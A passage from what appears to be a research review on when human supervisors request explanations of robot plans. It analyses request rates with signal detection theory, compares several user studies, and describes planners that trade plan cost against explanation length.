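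Plans that looked impossible are a special case. Given the threatened 400-point penalty, someone who took the map literally and saw a route through a wall should have passed or asked for an explanation.

### Working out what has changed

A supervisor may also work out for herself how the robot's model differs from her own. If she concludes that rubble has blocked A, then B is optimal on her corrected map, and she doesn't need the robot to explain its plan.

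This inference relies on an assumption that people make readily. According to *Cues to intention bias action perception toward the most efficient trajectory*, people generally expect others to take the most efficient path and to spend extra energy only when they have to overcome an obstacle. Infants have a similar expectation. In an experiment described in *Sharing the World*, nine-month-olds repeatedly saw a ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball, and they were surprised if it still jumped once the obstacle was gone. The infants knew whether the obstacle was there and used that to judge the movement. To work out the change, a supervisor has to reason the other way, from a detour to an obstacle she cannot see.

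Chakraborti and colleagues point out that people can correct their own maps by watching a robot succeed, but this applies only to plans the robot has already carried out. Participants in the game saw only proposed plans. When a robot drives through a wall marked on the map, it proves that the wall is gone, but a planned route drawn through the wall shows only that the robot expects to get through. Participants who relied on the drawn route also had to give little weight to the threat of losing 400 points.

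A new opening lies on the robot's route, so the participant can see where her map must be wrong. A blocked passage is harder to identify because it lies on a route the robot avoided. In the corridor example, only A could be blocked, but if five routes on her map looked better than the robot's, she would have to explain why it avoided all five. A single blockage might explain this if the five routes shared a doorway. If they didn't, she might be confident that something had changed without knowing what, and she would be trusting the robot's map.

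This kind of silence should therefore be common on maps where one blocked passage would explain the whole plan, and rare where several separate changes are needed to explain it. The minimally complete explanations in the experiment contained 2.5 corrections on average, so participants often had to find more than one change.

### Measuring both errors together

The rates of under-asking and over-asking mean little separately, because a person could avoid under-asking by asking about every plan, or avoid over-asking by never asking, without using the map to decide. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people tell two situations apart from how readily they say yes, as when they judge whether a faint signal was present. *Beyond detection rate* gives a short introduction to the theory.

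Here the "signal" is a plan that is suboptimal on the participant's map, and saying yes means asking for an explanation. There are four possible outcomes.

| | She asks | She does not ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan is suboptimal on her map | Hit | Miss (under-asking) |
| Plan is optimal on her map | False alarm (over-asking) | Correct rejection |

The theory assumes that every plan gives a participant some amount of doubt, and that she asks for an explanation when her doubt passes a threshold, called the criterion. Plans that look suboptimal produce more doubt on average, but the amounts vary, so some plans that look good worry her more than some that look suboptimal. In the simplest version, the amounts for each kind of plan form a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width.

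If she lowers her criterion, she will ask about more plans of both kinds, so she will have more hits and more false alarms. She can reduce both misses and false alarms only if the two curves move further apart. The sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the curves' averages, measured in standard deviations.

Both quantities can be calculated from the hit rate $H$ and the false alarm rate $F$. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0, and $z(0.84)$ is about 1 because 84 per cent of the curve lies below the point one standard deviation above the average. The formulas, as given in *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, are:

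$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The second quantity, $c$, is the position of the criterion. A positive value means the person leans towards saying no, which here means not asking, and a negative value means she leans towards asking.

For the HRI report, $z(0.60)$ is 0.25 and $z(0.33)$ is −0.44, so $d'$ is 0.69 and $c$ is 0.09. The same calculation for the IJCAI report uses a hit rate of 77.5 per cent.

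| | HRI report | IJCAI report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests about plans that looked suboptimal | 60% | 77.5% |
| Requests about explicable plans | 33% | 33% |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Criterion $c$ | +0.09 | −0.16 |

A sensitivity of 0 would mean that requests for an explanation were unrelated to how the plan looked on the map. A randomly chosen poor-looking plan would cause more doubt than a randomly chosen good-looking one 69 per cent of the time at a sensitivity of 0.7, and 80 per cent of the time at 1.2.

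People under-asked more often than they over-asked in the HRI report (40 against 33 per cent), but less often in the IJCAI report (22.5 against 33 per cent). The criterion therefore has opposite signs in the two reports, and the published figures don't show whether people tend to ask too much or too little.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If the IJCAI rates come from 41 poor-looking and 13 explicable plans, the 95 per cent interval for $c$ runs from about −0.6 to 0.25. For the HRI rates, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, even if those rates cover the whole experiment. Both intervals include zero, and they would be wider if they allowed for repeated responses from the same people.

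A criterion of zero means that the two errors are equally common, but it is not necessarily the best criterion. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* points out that observers can adjust their criterion to the payoffs. Leaning towards asking was sensible in the game because a request had little downside compared with a wrong verdict.

A $d'$ calculated from requests also does not fully measure how well people read maps, because a participant who spotted every detour but trusted the robot would ask about poor-looking plans no more often than about good ones. To measure what people noticed, researchers would need to apply the same formulas to participants' verdicts about their own maps, given before any explanation.

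### Two kinds of participant

The calculation treats the 27 participants as if they were one person. If they fell into two groups, as the bimodal request rates suggest, the pooled figures can mislead about both errors.

In this invented example, half of the participants tend to ask for explanations and half rarely ask. Both groups see the same mix of plans.

| | Asked about plans that looked suboptimal | Asked about explicable plans | $d'$ | $c$ |
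| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habitual askers | 92% | 62% | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Rare askers | 28% | 4% | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Pooled | 60% | 33% | 0.7 | +0.1 |

The pooled rates match the HRI report. The pooled criterion is close to zero, which would suggest that people lean neither toward asking nor against it, although everyone in the example leans strongly one way or the other. The pooled sensitivity is also too low, because the two groups differ in how readily they ask. Each group on its own distinguishes the two kinds of plan about as well as the IJCAI figures suggest.

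The two errors come mostly from different people. Out of 100 explicable plans, half of them shown to each group, the habitual askers make 31 of the 33 requests for an explanation. Out of 100 poor-looking plans, the rare askers account for 36 of the 40 cases where someone does not ask. Few people would then both ask about good plans and not ask about bad ones, so we would not need a theory of why the same person does both.

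In their 2018 preprint, Chakraborti and colleagues describe participants who often asked for explanations as risk-averse and those who rarely asked as risk-taking. Request rates can't establish this. Someone who rarely asked might enjoy a gamble, but she might also see little risk in answering at once because she trusted the robot or her own map-reading. Anyone who wants to change her behaviour needs to know the reason. Showing her the better route would help if she had overlooked it, but not if she had seen it and deferred to the robot.

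### Records that could separate the explanations

The most useful data probably already exist, because the game had to store every verdict to calculate the scores. The published chart covers only verdicts that followed an explanation. A count of the verdicts given without asking for one would show how many of the participants who did not ask said "satisficing". If the HRI figure covers all 12 maps, people did not ask about roughly 104 of the robot's best plans. If they called 25 of these satisficing, being sure that the plan was poor could explain at most about a quarter of the cases in which they did not ask.

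Under each of the other three explanations, a person would judge the plan "optimal", so the verdict doesn't show which explanation is right. Confidence ratings would help only a little. Someone who worked out the change should be confident, but Sukkerd and colleagues found that people who miss a better route are about as confident as people who correctly accept the best one.

A new experiment could ask participants who did not request an explanation to draw the best route on their own map and mark where they think the map is wrong, after they have judged the plan. A participant who had missed the better route would draw the robot's route or a worse one. A participant who had seen the better route but trusted the robot would draw the better route but could only guess where the error was. Someone who had worked out the error would mark it in a plausible place. The questions might make people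 look harder at later maps, so researchers should ask them only at the end or on a few maps chosen at random.

The researchers could also tell half the participants that the robot has the same old floor plan as they do. Those participants would have no newer map to defer to and no reason to infer a blockage from a detour. Anyone who doesn't ask because they missed a better route would still not ask.

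Response times would add some evidence. Participants who work out a change should answer slowly because this takes thought, and more slowly when there are several changes. Participants can quickly defer to the robot or reject an obvious detour. A missed route is harder to identify from response time, because a participant may miss it after a glance or a long search. Response times would have to be compared between answers to the same map, since complicated maps slow everyone down.

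To test whether there are two kinds of participant, researchers need to know how often each person asks about each kind of plan. If some people are habitual askers and others rarely ask, those who ask most about poor-looking plans should also ask most about good-looking ones. If the errors come from hard maps instead, most people should make some errors of both kinds. Participants in the rescue-map study each saw far too few explicable plans for researchers to estimate individual rates. If each person saw 20 such plans, a rate of 30 per cent would have a margin of error of about 20 points, which is precise enough to distinguish someone who asks about 62 per cent of good-looking plans from someone who asks about 4 per cent.

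## Explanation requests in other experiments with costs or rewards

The rescue-map experiment had only 27 participants, so it matters whether people in other experiments requested explanations in the same way. Several other experiments made asking take time or effort, or paid people for good decisions. The published results don't give separate request rates for plans that looked good and plans that looked poor, so they can't confirm how common over-asking and under-asking are. But some people in these experiments didn't ask even when asking was free and could have helped them, and sometimes people asked less when more money was at stake.

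### Asking what a plan leaves out

In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) gave online workers planning problems with more goals than any one plan could achieve. In Parent's Afternoon, a parent has limited time to take family members to their activities, do the shopping and get everyone home. In Transport, trucks deliver packages with limited fuel, and in Rovers, a Mars rover collects data with limited power and time.

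Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants tried to score as many as possible. They worked in rounds.

1. The participant ticked the goals she wanted the plan to achieve.
2. The planner looked for a plan that achieved them all.
3. She could ask why the plan left out some other goal or, if there was no plan, why not.
4. She changed her selection and tried again.

When she asked a question, she learned what she would have to give up. If she asked why she couldn't go shopping before sports, for instance, the answer might be that her child would then miss the music lesson. Sometimes the answer was that she could add the goal without giving anything up. If no plan existed, she saw sets of her chosen goals that were incompatible, and dropping any one goal from a set would make the rest of that set possible.

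Model reconciliation would not help here, because a participant may have understood every fact about the afternoon without seeing that three errands would not all fit into it.

Participants received £5 and a bonus of up to £2.50 that grew with their score. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the study with 40 people per problem and gives the bonus levels as £1.50 for 60 per cent of the possible points, £2 for 80 per cent and £2.50 for all of them. A progress bar showed participants how far they had got, so they did not have to judge a plan's quality themselves. Asking questions took time but carried no other penalty.

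Even so, participants had reason to weigh the bonuses against their time. The base pay came to £7.50 an hour, so the 50p for reaching the next bonus level equalled four minutes' pay. Many people left once they had 60 per cent of the points. A participant who stopped asking questions may have understood the problem, or may have decided that another 50p wasn't worth the trouble.

On each problem, 50 people could ask questions and 50 could not. Those who could ask had a higher average score throughout, but the difference was not always statistically significant. These are the p-values for the difference in average scores:

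| Problem | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transport | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Parent's Afternoon | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rovers | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The comparison is flawed because the researchers excluded people who could have asked questions but never did. This removed about a quarter of the first-time users from the group that could ask questions, while similar people stayed in the other group. If such people scored 50 per cent of the possible points and everyone else scored 70 per cent, with or without explanations, the group that could ask questions would average 70 per cent after the exclusions and the other group 65 per cent. The explanations may well have helped, but probably by less than the measured difference.

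The excluded people are the most relevant to under-asking. In the earlier version, 11 of the 50 people who could ask questions asked none on the main problem. They knew how to ask, because everyone first had to ask a question on a practice problem. The answers could have raised their bonus, and the progress bar showed them when a plan fell short. Eifler and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the tool and the limited time people spent on it discouraged them. One participant deliberately avoided questions, saying they were "not a person who would like to ask questions", and another asked only as a last resort. This reluctance has little to do with how a plan looks, and surveys in which asking is free, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, could not have detected it.

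Neither version of the paper gives the average number of questions people asked, but the earlier one compares each person's number of questions with their score. The correlations were 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30 on the three problems, and none was statistically significant with 20 people per problem. With that many people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.30 runs from about −0.16 to 0.66. Even a statistically significant correlation would not show that asking questions improved people's plans, because those who kept working for longer had time both to ask more questions and to score more points.

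The researchers stored every question with its time and the plan it was about, and Eifler and colleagues have published their data. These records could show whether people asked more questions when their current plan scored badly, which would be useful to compare with the rescue maps.

### Explanations on request in a collapsed building

*Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021) used a setting much closer to the rescue maps. Each of 60 participants worked with a robot searching for victims in a partly collapsed building, simulated in the video game Minecraft. The participant followed the search on a video feed and marked victims and structural changes on a floor plan drawn before the collapse. A researcher secretly played the robot. Each of the two 20-minute missions had a planned route, but four blocked passages and four new openings gave the robot reason to leave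 it.

The experiment had four versions, with 15 participants in each:

- The robot explained every departure from the route without being asked, and answered further questions.
- The robot explained only if the participant asked.
- The robot explained only if asked, but the participant had begun her training session by asking it a question.
- The robot never explained, and apologised if the participant asked it to.

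Participants earned \$10 an hour regardless of how well they did. To ask a question, they had to type it into a chat window, which took their attention away from the map and the video.

In pilot tests of the second version, most participants did not request information, so the researchers created the third version, which added training to encourage requests. In the main experiment, participants with this training asked more questions about things such as the robot's location and progress, but they did not ask "why" more often than participants without it.

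People did not necessarily ask for too few explanations. They could often see on the video that a passage was blocked, so they already knew why the robot had turned away. Chiou and colleagues think people may have needed an explanation only when they missed the reason on the screen. The rescue-map participants, by contrast, saw only a line drawn on a map and had to guess what the robot knew.

The published counts aren't enough to answer the question. The researchers counted an explanation each time the robot answered a "why" question, which matches the number of requests only if the robot answered every one. In the version where it never explained, people could have asked many times without adding to the count. The researchers also don't report how many of the robot's departures from the route led to a question.

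The four versions did not differ significantly in the share of victims that participants recorded correctly, the accuracy of their maps or their workload. Maps were more accurate when the robot always explained than in the version with question training (p = 0.02), but this is one of six possible pairwise comparisons, and the overall test was not significant.

Chiou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a moderate number of explanations works best. In the curves they fitted to the data, performance and map accuracy rise and then fall as the number of explanations grows. If they used the raw counts, both curves peak at about one explanation per mission, so "moderate" would mean very few. Participants largely set this number themselves by choosing whether to ask, so the curves can't show that one more explanation would have helped or harmed anyone.

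### Watching the robot instead

A supervisor can also find out what a robot is doing by watching it, but this takes attention away from her other work. Zahedi and Sreedharan's participants watched the robot less as their trust rose. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) tested whether people also watch a robot less if they receive an explanation in advance.

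The 60 participants played Snake, a video game they could not pause, while a small robot drove across three maps in turn. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Half of them received only this instruction, and the other half were also told that the robot's programming was meant to keep it off those squares. Watching the robot took time away from the game, so the researchers used key presses and lost games to estimate how closely people were watching.

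On the first two maps, participants who heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer games than those who did not. On the third map, the two groups were about equal. This change across the maps was statistically significant for both key presses (p = 0.045) and lost games (p = 0.014). However, the explanation had no significant effect overall, and the differences on individual maps were not significant either. Both groups reported the robot's errors quickly and accurately.

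Rosenthal and Carter attribute this to novelty. In their view, the explanation let people concentrate on the game while the robot was unfamiliar, and by the third map everyone had seen how it behaved. But all participants saw the maps in the same order, so something about the third map itself could also have removed the difference.

The explanation may have mainly reassured participants. Someone who hears that a robot avoids comets will expect fewer errors and look up less often. The reassurance was misleading in this experiment because every participant saw the robot enter the wrong squares on two of the three maps.

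The researchers decided who received the explanation, so the experiment can't show who would have asked for it. It does suggest that asking for an explanation of how a robot generally behaves can save a supervisor some watching later. Asking had no such benefit with the rescue maps, because each map was new and an explanation of one plan was of little use for the next.

### When higher stakes reduce requests

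In a lending experiment, Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that people asked for fewer explanations when more depended on their decision. Participants acted as loan officers for a private lender and used an AI system's predictions of who would default on real loans of \$10,000 each. According to the design registered by Chan (2025), *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, each participant decided whether the lender would approve two loans or only one.

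One group received a fixed bonus, and the other received a bonus only if the borrower repaid the loan. Altiorem, a library of sustainable-finance research, gives the amounts as \$0.50 and \$1.00 in its summary *Preference for explainable AI*. Participants chose whether to see the prediction and whether to see its explanation.

Participants whose bonus depended on loan repayment sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations. An explanation could reveal that the system had marked a borrower down for being a woman or not being White. Participants who learned this were more likely to overrule the system, even though its recommendation was more profitable. Those who skipped the explanation could follow the recommendation without learning whether the borrower's gender or race had affected it. Participants avoided explanations less when they were presented as purely financial or left out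 the borrowers' demographics.

A route through a damaged building seldom reveals anything of this sort, so Chan's result probably doesn't explain the lack of explanation requests on the rescue maps. But it does show that people can decline an explanation even when they expect to learn something from it.

In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants also made substantially fewer requests when their answers had monetary consequences, though they were asking an AI for answers, not explanations. When they had the advice, monetary stakes made them more likely to override it, which improved their accuracy, so asking less may have been sensible. Chan's participants, however, sought predictions when their pay depended on the outcome. How stakes affect requests seems to depend on what people expect from the help.

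In a second experiment, Chan (2025, *Value of AI Explanations*) asked participants to predict whether a loan applicant had repaid and to state how much they would pay to see an explanation of the AI's prediction. Some had private information that they could combine with the explanation. They undervalued the explanation even when it would have made their predictions more accurate.

Chan attributes this to a failure of contingent reasoning. Contingent reasoning means working out in advance what one would do after each possible answer, and the corridor example shows why it is hard. Suppose the supervisor knows that a crew cleared the rubble from corridor A this morning. If the robot is avoiding A because of the rubble, its map is out of date and she should overrule it. If it is avoiding A because of a locked door she hasn't heard about, B is the right route. She could learn the reason from an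 explanation, but to see that it is worth requesting, she has to think through both answers before she hears either, and she may not do that if she thinks "I already know about the rubble."

### How the experiments compare

The differences in design limit what these experiments can add to the evidence from the rescue maps.

| Experiment | What a request cost | What a good decision earned | Did researchers know how good the plan was? | Were requests recorded? |
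| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chakraborti and colleagues, rescue maps | 5 points | 50 points, towards a bonus of up to \$10 | Yes, on both maps | Yes |
| Eifler and colleagues | Time | Up to £2.50 | Yes, from its score | Yes, but people who never asked were left out |
| Chiou and colleagues | Typing and attention | Nothing beyond hourly pay | No measure of the route's cost | Only "why" questions that the robot answered |
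| Rosenthal and Carter | No requests possible; watching took attention from a game | No bonus mentioned | Yes, the errors were planned | No, only signs of watching |
| Zahedi and Sreedharan | No requests; watching cost 100 points | Avoiding a 200-point loss | Yes | No, only choices to watch |
| Chan, loan decisions | No price mentioned | \$0.50 fixed, or \$1.00 on repayment | No plan; the outcome was repayment | Yes |
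| Chan, pricing experiment | A price the participant was willing to pay | Not stated | No plan; the outcome was repayment | Stated prices |

Only the rescue-map experiment had a price for asking, a reward for judging the plan correctly, and researchers who knew how good each plan was on the participant's own map. All three are needed to tell whether a request was over-asking and whether it was worth its price. In the other experiments, the best evidence that people don't ask when a question could help comes from the participants Eifler and colleagues excluded.

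### Putting a price on information

Both errors could also come from how people generally value information. *Belief updating and the demand for information* (Ambuehl and Li, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which people valued imperfect information that could guide an economic decision. When the information became more reliable, people's valuations rose too little, so they undervalued high-quality information. They were also disproportionately attracted to information that might make them certain. Ambuehl and Li attribute both biases to how people update their beliefs, not to their attitude to risk. Some people consistently changed their beliefs more than others did when they received information.

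A weak response to quality does not by itself make someone both request explanations that aren't worth the cost and skip ones that are. Suppose a participant values every explanation halfway between its true worth and 6 points. She values an explanation worth 2 points at 4, and one worth 10 at 8. If asking costs 5 points, she still correctly skips the first and requests the second.

But her valuations are now closer to the price, so a passing doubt or lapse of attention can more easily change her decision. If her valuations vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 4 points, her chances of asking are as follows.

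| Plan | True value of an explanation | Chance of asking if she values it accurately on average | Chance of asking if she responds half as strongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks good | 2 points | 23% | 40% |
| Looks poor | 10 points | 89% | 77% |

The weak response makes both errors more common. The right-hand column looks something like the rescue-map results, but the rates depend on invented numbers.

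Overvaluing certainty could cause over-asking more directly. A rescue-map participant who was already 95 per cent sure of her verdict might ask for an explanation to become certain, even though asking would lose her a little on average. She might not ask about a much more puzzling plan if she expected the explanation to leave her with some doubt.

No one has tested this account on robot plans, and it may not carry over. Researchers can set the reliability of information in a laboratory, but a person looking at a robot's route doesn't know what the explanation will contain or how much it will improve her judgment. She might respond weakly to the explanation's quality because she can't tell how good it will be. People may instead ask too rarely because they miss routes.

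To test the account, researchers could tell participants that an explanation settles the question in 60, 80 or 100 per cent of cases, and ask for the most points they would give up for it in each condition. Under the rescue-map scoring, someone who is 70 per cent sure of her verdict should be willing to give up 12.6, 16.8 and 21 points respectively, a rise of 4.2 at each step. If her offers rose by less, she would be responding too weakly to the explanation's quality. An especially large rise between 80 and 100 per cent would suggest that she was giving up extra points for certainty.

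## How a robot can predict and plan for requests

A robot that could predict a request for an explanation could choose a plan that needs less explaining, or explain before anyone asks. Researchers have built several tools for this, but most don't predict the request itself. Some compare the plan's cost with the lowest possible cost on the person's map, and others estimate whether the person will think well of the robot's behaviour. In the rescue-map experiment, the cost comparison only roughly predicted who would ask. A person who thinks badly of a plan may still see no reason to question it.

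### The balancing planner

Balanced plans come from a planner called MEGA, which Chakraborti and colleagues designed to minimise

$$|E| + \alpha\,\bigl[C(\pi, M_R) - C^*(M_R)\bigr].$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of corrections in the explanation, and the bracket is the extra cost of the robot's plan over its best plan. The designer chooses $\alpha$, the number of corrections that one unit of extra cost is worth. The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must be optimal on the person's map once she has heard the corrections.

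Like the search for a minimally complete explanation, MEGA corrects the person's map one step at a time. For each version of the map, it finds the best plan and calculates the formula's value. It stops when a version's best plan is also the robot's best plan, then picks the version with the lowest value. In the two-corridor example, the supervisor's original map gives corridor A. This plan needs no explanation but costs the robot 5 more than B, so its value is $5\alpha$. Correcting the cost of A gives corridor B, with one correction and no extra cost, so its value is 1. The robot takes A if $\alpha$ is below 0.2 and B if it is above.

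In the rescue-map experiment, the robot's best plan had an average cost of 5.5. Balanced plans, the third option, averaged 8.5 (3 more), and explicable plans averaged 16 (10.5 more).

| Plan | Value of the formula | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.6$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicable | $10.5\alpha$ | **1.05** | 3.15 | 6.3 |
| Balanced | $1 + 3\alpha$ | 1.3 | **1.9** | 2.8 |
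| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |

The explicable plan has the lowest value when $\alpha$ is below about 0.13, the balanced plan when $\alpha$ is between 0.13 and 0.5, and the robot's best plan when $\alpha$ is above 0.5. This is only an illustration, because the averages come from different sets of maps (124 cases for the robot's best plan, 25 for balanced plans and 40 for explicable ones). These thresholds could be quite different on any one map.

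Setting $\alpha$ to 0 makes the planner ignore the robot's costs and choose the plan that needs the shortest explanation. The robot may still have to explain something. For example, if rubble has completely closed the route the person expects, the robot has to tell her so whichever plan it chooses.

This search is also slow. With ten differences between the models, a simplified version of the planner took between 16 and 93 minutes on three bartending problems. But the robot searches before it presents the plan, so the person does not have to wait for an explanation. The search doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so to use a different value for a new supervisor, the robot only has to compare the stored results again.

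### What the requests do to the formula

The formula suits a robot that always gives the explanation together with the plan. If the robot waits for a request instead, the length of the explanation matters only when someone asks, and every request also interrupts the person's work. Let $k$ be the cost of the interruption, measured in corrections. A version of the formula that allows for this would be

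$$P(\text{ask} \mid \pi)\,\bigl(k + |E|\bigr) + \alpha\,\bigl[C(\pi, M_R) - C^*(M_R)\bigr].$$

The reconstructed request rates are 31 per cent for explicable plans, 75 per cent for balanced plans and 79 per cent for the robot's best plan. If an interruption is as bad as three corrections, these rates make the explicable plan the best choice when $\alpha$ is below about 0.28. The limit would be 0.40 if nobody asked about explicable plans, as the theory predicts. The extra requests therefore weaken the case for explicable plans but don't remove it, because people still ask about them far less often than about the others.

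This version adds no penalty when the supervisor stays silent, although her silence may cause problems. If she doesn't ask about a puzzling plan, she may reject it or approve it for the wrong reason. The robot can avoid this by explaining without being asked, but she then has to read the explanation even if she had already worked out what was wrong with her map.

The formula also leaves out the person's effort. After seeing the requests, Chakraborti and colleagues proposed accounting for how hard plans and explanations are for the person to analyse. They did not give a formula, but one could add a term for effort. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the explicable plan in the table scores 1.05 and the balanced plan 1.3, where lower is better. If the explicable route has several similar alternatives and takes 3 units of effort to check, while the balanced one takes 1, a weight of 0.2 per unit changes the scores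 to 1.65 and 1.5. The robot would then do better with the balanced plan and its one correction.

### Learning the trade-off for each person

The other proposal is to learn $\alpha$ for each user, because the request rates seemed to fall into two groups. If the groups are real, a robot could quickly identify which one a person belongs to. In an invented example, habitual askers request explanations for 92 per cent of poor-looking plans and 62 per cent of good-looking ones, while rare askers do so for 28 and 4 per cent respectively. With no prior information about a new supervisor, the robot could update its estimate of their group after a single plan.

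| What she does | Chance that she is a habitual asker |
| --- | --- |
| Asks about a good-looking plan | 94% |
| Asks about a poor-looking plan | 77% |
| Does not ask about a good-looking plan | 28% |
| Does not ask about a poor-looking plan | 10% |

A request to explain a good-looking plan is the most informative, because people who rarely ask for explanations almost never ask about such a plan. The robot would therefore learn most by showing some plans of each kind at first, even if it later settled on one kind.

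The robot cannot choose $\alpha$ from her group alone, though. Replacing its best plan with an explicable one raises the plan cost by 10.5 units on average. In this example, the replacement prevents 30 requests per 100 plans from a habitual asker and 24 from a rare asker, so each request avoided adds 35 units for the habitual asker and 44 for the rare asker. These figures are close, even though the two people behave very differently. A habitual asker might also enjoy explanations, in which case the robot would have no reason to avoid her requests.

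To learn $\alpha$ itself, the robot would need to see how a person weighs the cost of its plan against the number of corrections she has to read. It could offer her a choice between its best plan, which needs 2.5 corrections on average, and a balanced plan, which needs only one but has a cost that is higher by 3. Choosing the balanced plan implies an $\alpha$ below 0.5. The robot would have to tell her the cost of each plan, since she can't work it out from an outdated map. Several such choices with different costs would narrow the range. Her answers might still change with the circumstances, because a supervisor in a hurry may want both less to read and a faster robot.

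### Explanations as steps in the plan

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats an explanation as an action the robot can take, with its own cost. An ordinary planner can then choose when the robot drives and when it speaks. The planner tracks where the robot is, what the person believes about the situation, and what she thinks each action does. The robot may take an action only if it is possible and the person believes it is possible. Telling her "The passage is clear" is then a step in the plan that makes later moves acceptable to her.

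A route can look possible but wasteful to a person, so the planner also checks whether the finished plan is optimal in the person's updated model and rejects it if it isn't.

In one example, a robot has to cross a damaged building and looks for a plan with a low point total. An ordinary move adds 10 points and going through a door adds 20. When each explanation adds 1 point, the robot takes its best route, which has eight moves, after correcting two of a person's beliefs by telling her that one passage is open and another is blocked. When each explanation adds 100 points, that plan would total 280, so the robot instead goes through a door that she believes is locked. This route adds only about 20 points more than the best one, and the robot has to explain only the blocked passage, because she sees that the door is unlocked when the robot opens it. If a penalty also replaces the strict optimality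 check, the robot takes the door route and explains nothing.

MEGA can't use actions that double as explanations. Its simplified version can also miss balanced plans, because it checks only one optimal plan for each version of the map. Sreedharan and colleagues compared the older search with the new method on 15 problems in each of five domains. The new method solved all 15 elevator problems, while the older search solved one. On problems about a robot with grippers, where the models differed less, the older search solved six and the new method five.

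The method predicts the person's verdict by comparing costs, and the researchers ran no new user study. They note that corrections alone may not be enough for people who can't work out the implications, but the planner handles only missing information.

### Learning from people's labels

A robot can also learn what puzzles people by asking them. Kulkarni and colleagues had 20 licensed drivers label the actions in 40 plans for a self-driving car as explicable or not. Four drivers judged each plan, and its score was the share of its actions that they found explicable.

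The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict this score from the distance between the plan and the one people would expect. They measured this distance by comparing the two plans' actions, the links between one action and the next, and the sequence of situations the plans passed through. If they had compared only the actions, a car that signals after changing lane would have a distance of zero from one that signals first, although only the second order makes sense to other drivers.

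The best model accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores for the car and 75 per cent for a delivery robot, which had only 40 training examples. Kulkarni and colleagues do not report testing the model on plans left out of its training. They got better evidence from a separate test, in which they used the model to guide the search for new plans and ten people rated the results. These plans scored higher than the most efficient ones on all 13 driving problems.

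The expected plans came from a model of drivers' beliefs, which the researchers built partly from a vote. For example, 16 of the 20 drivers thought the car should stay in the centre of its lane unless it was changing lanes, so the model included this belief. The other four might find different plans puzzling than the majority would. Averages over raters hide such disagreements, which matter if the robot has only one passenger.

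The researchers collected these judgments by asking people about every action, so the labels don't show what a passenger would notice or ask about unprompted. A score for each action could still help a robot choose what to explain, because it would show which step people found odd.

### Predicting competence from movement

People often watch a robot move without seeing its plan. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) used data from 60 people who followed a robot through a virtual warehouse. The software paused at random moments so that participants could say how competent the robot was and how clear its intentions were. This gave 2,964 samples, each covering eight seconds of movement.

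The researchers built a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of what influences what, with probabilities attached. They drew the diagram themselves and learned the probabilities from the data. Perceived competence depended on the robot's starting angle to the goal, how much it turned in total, how its heading changed, and whether it got closer to the goal. They counted ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 as high and the rest as low.

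When tested on people whose data it had not used, the network classified 83.5 per cent of competence ratings correctly, compared with 81.4 per cent for the best earlier method. Its F1 score, which combines the share of high ratings it finds with the share of its high predictions that are correct, was 0.78, compared with 0.73. These gains are small compared with the variation between participants. The network's clearer advantage is that it shows which part of the movement led to a low prediction, so the robot can change that part.

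The search looks for better behaviour by changing one feature of the movement by one step at a time. It stops when it finds a combination of features that appears often enough in the data and has a more than 90 per cent predicted chance of a high rating. For instance, if the robot is turning away from its goal, the better behaviour might be to turn towards it and move forward.

Diehl and colleagues tested this with 80 online participants, who watched overhead videos of the original and altered movements and rated how competent the robot would seem to its follower. In the ten scenes where the network had correctly predicted a low rating, the average rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59. The researchers call this an 83 per cent improvement, but a rise of 1.6 points is easier to interpret because percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1.

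In another ten scenes, the network had predicted a low rating, but the people who followed the robot had rated it 4 or 5. Online viewers gave the original movements in these scenes an average of 2.69, below the middle of the scale, and the revised ones 3.42. The researchers take this as a sign that the network had found behaviour an average user would want corrected. It could also mean that a robot looks different from above than it does to someone walking behind it.

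In the altered videos, the follower and passers-by moved as they had in the originals, even when the robot moved differently. The network also had no information about walls, and in one scene the supposedly better movement took the robot towards one. A robot that relied on this network alone could similarly head towards rubble, since going straight for the goal looks competent to anyone who doesn't know the way is blocked.

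In a later test with a real robot in corridors, Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (*Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, 2026) found that predicted competence was higher when the robot took a more direct path and lower when it turned unnecessarily. Predictions also agreed closely with labels that the researchers gave the robot's movements by hand (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers labelled the movements from an operator's point of view, so the labels are not the opinions of independent bystanders. The network's corrections to the robot's movement helped at corners and around obstacles, but made little difference where the robot already drove well.

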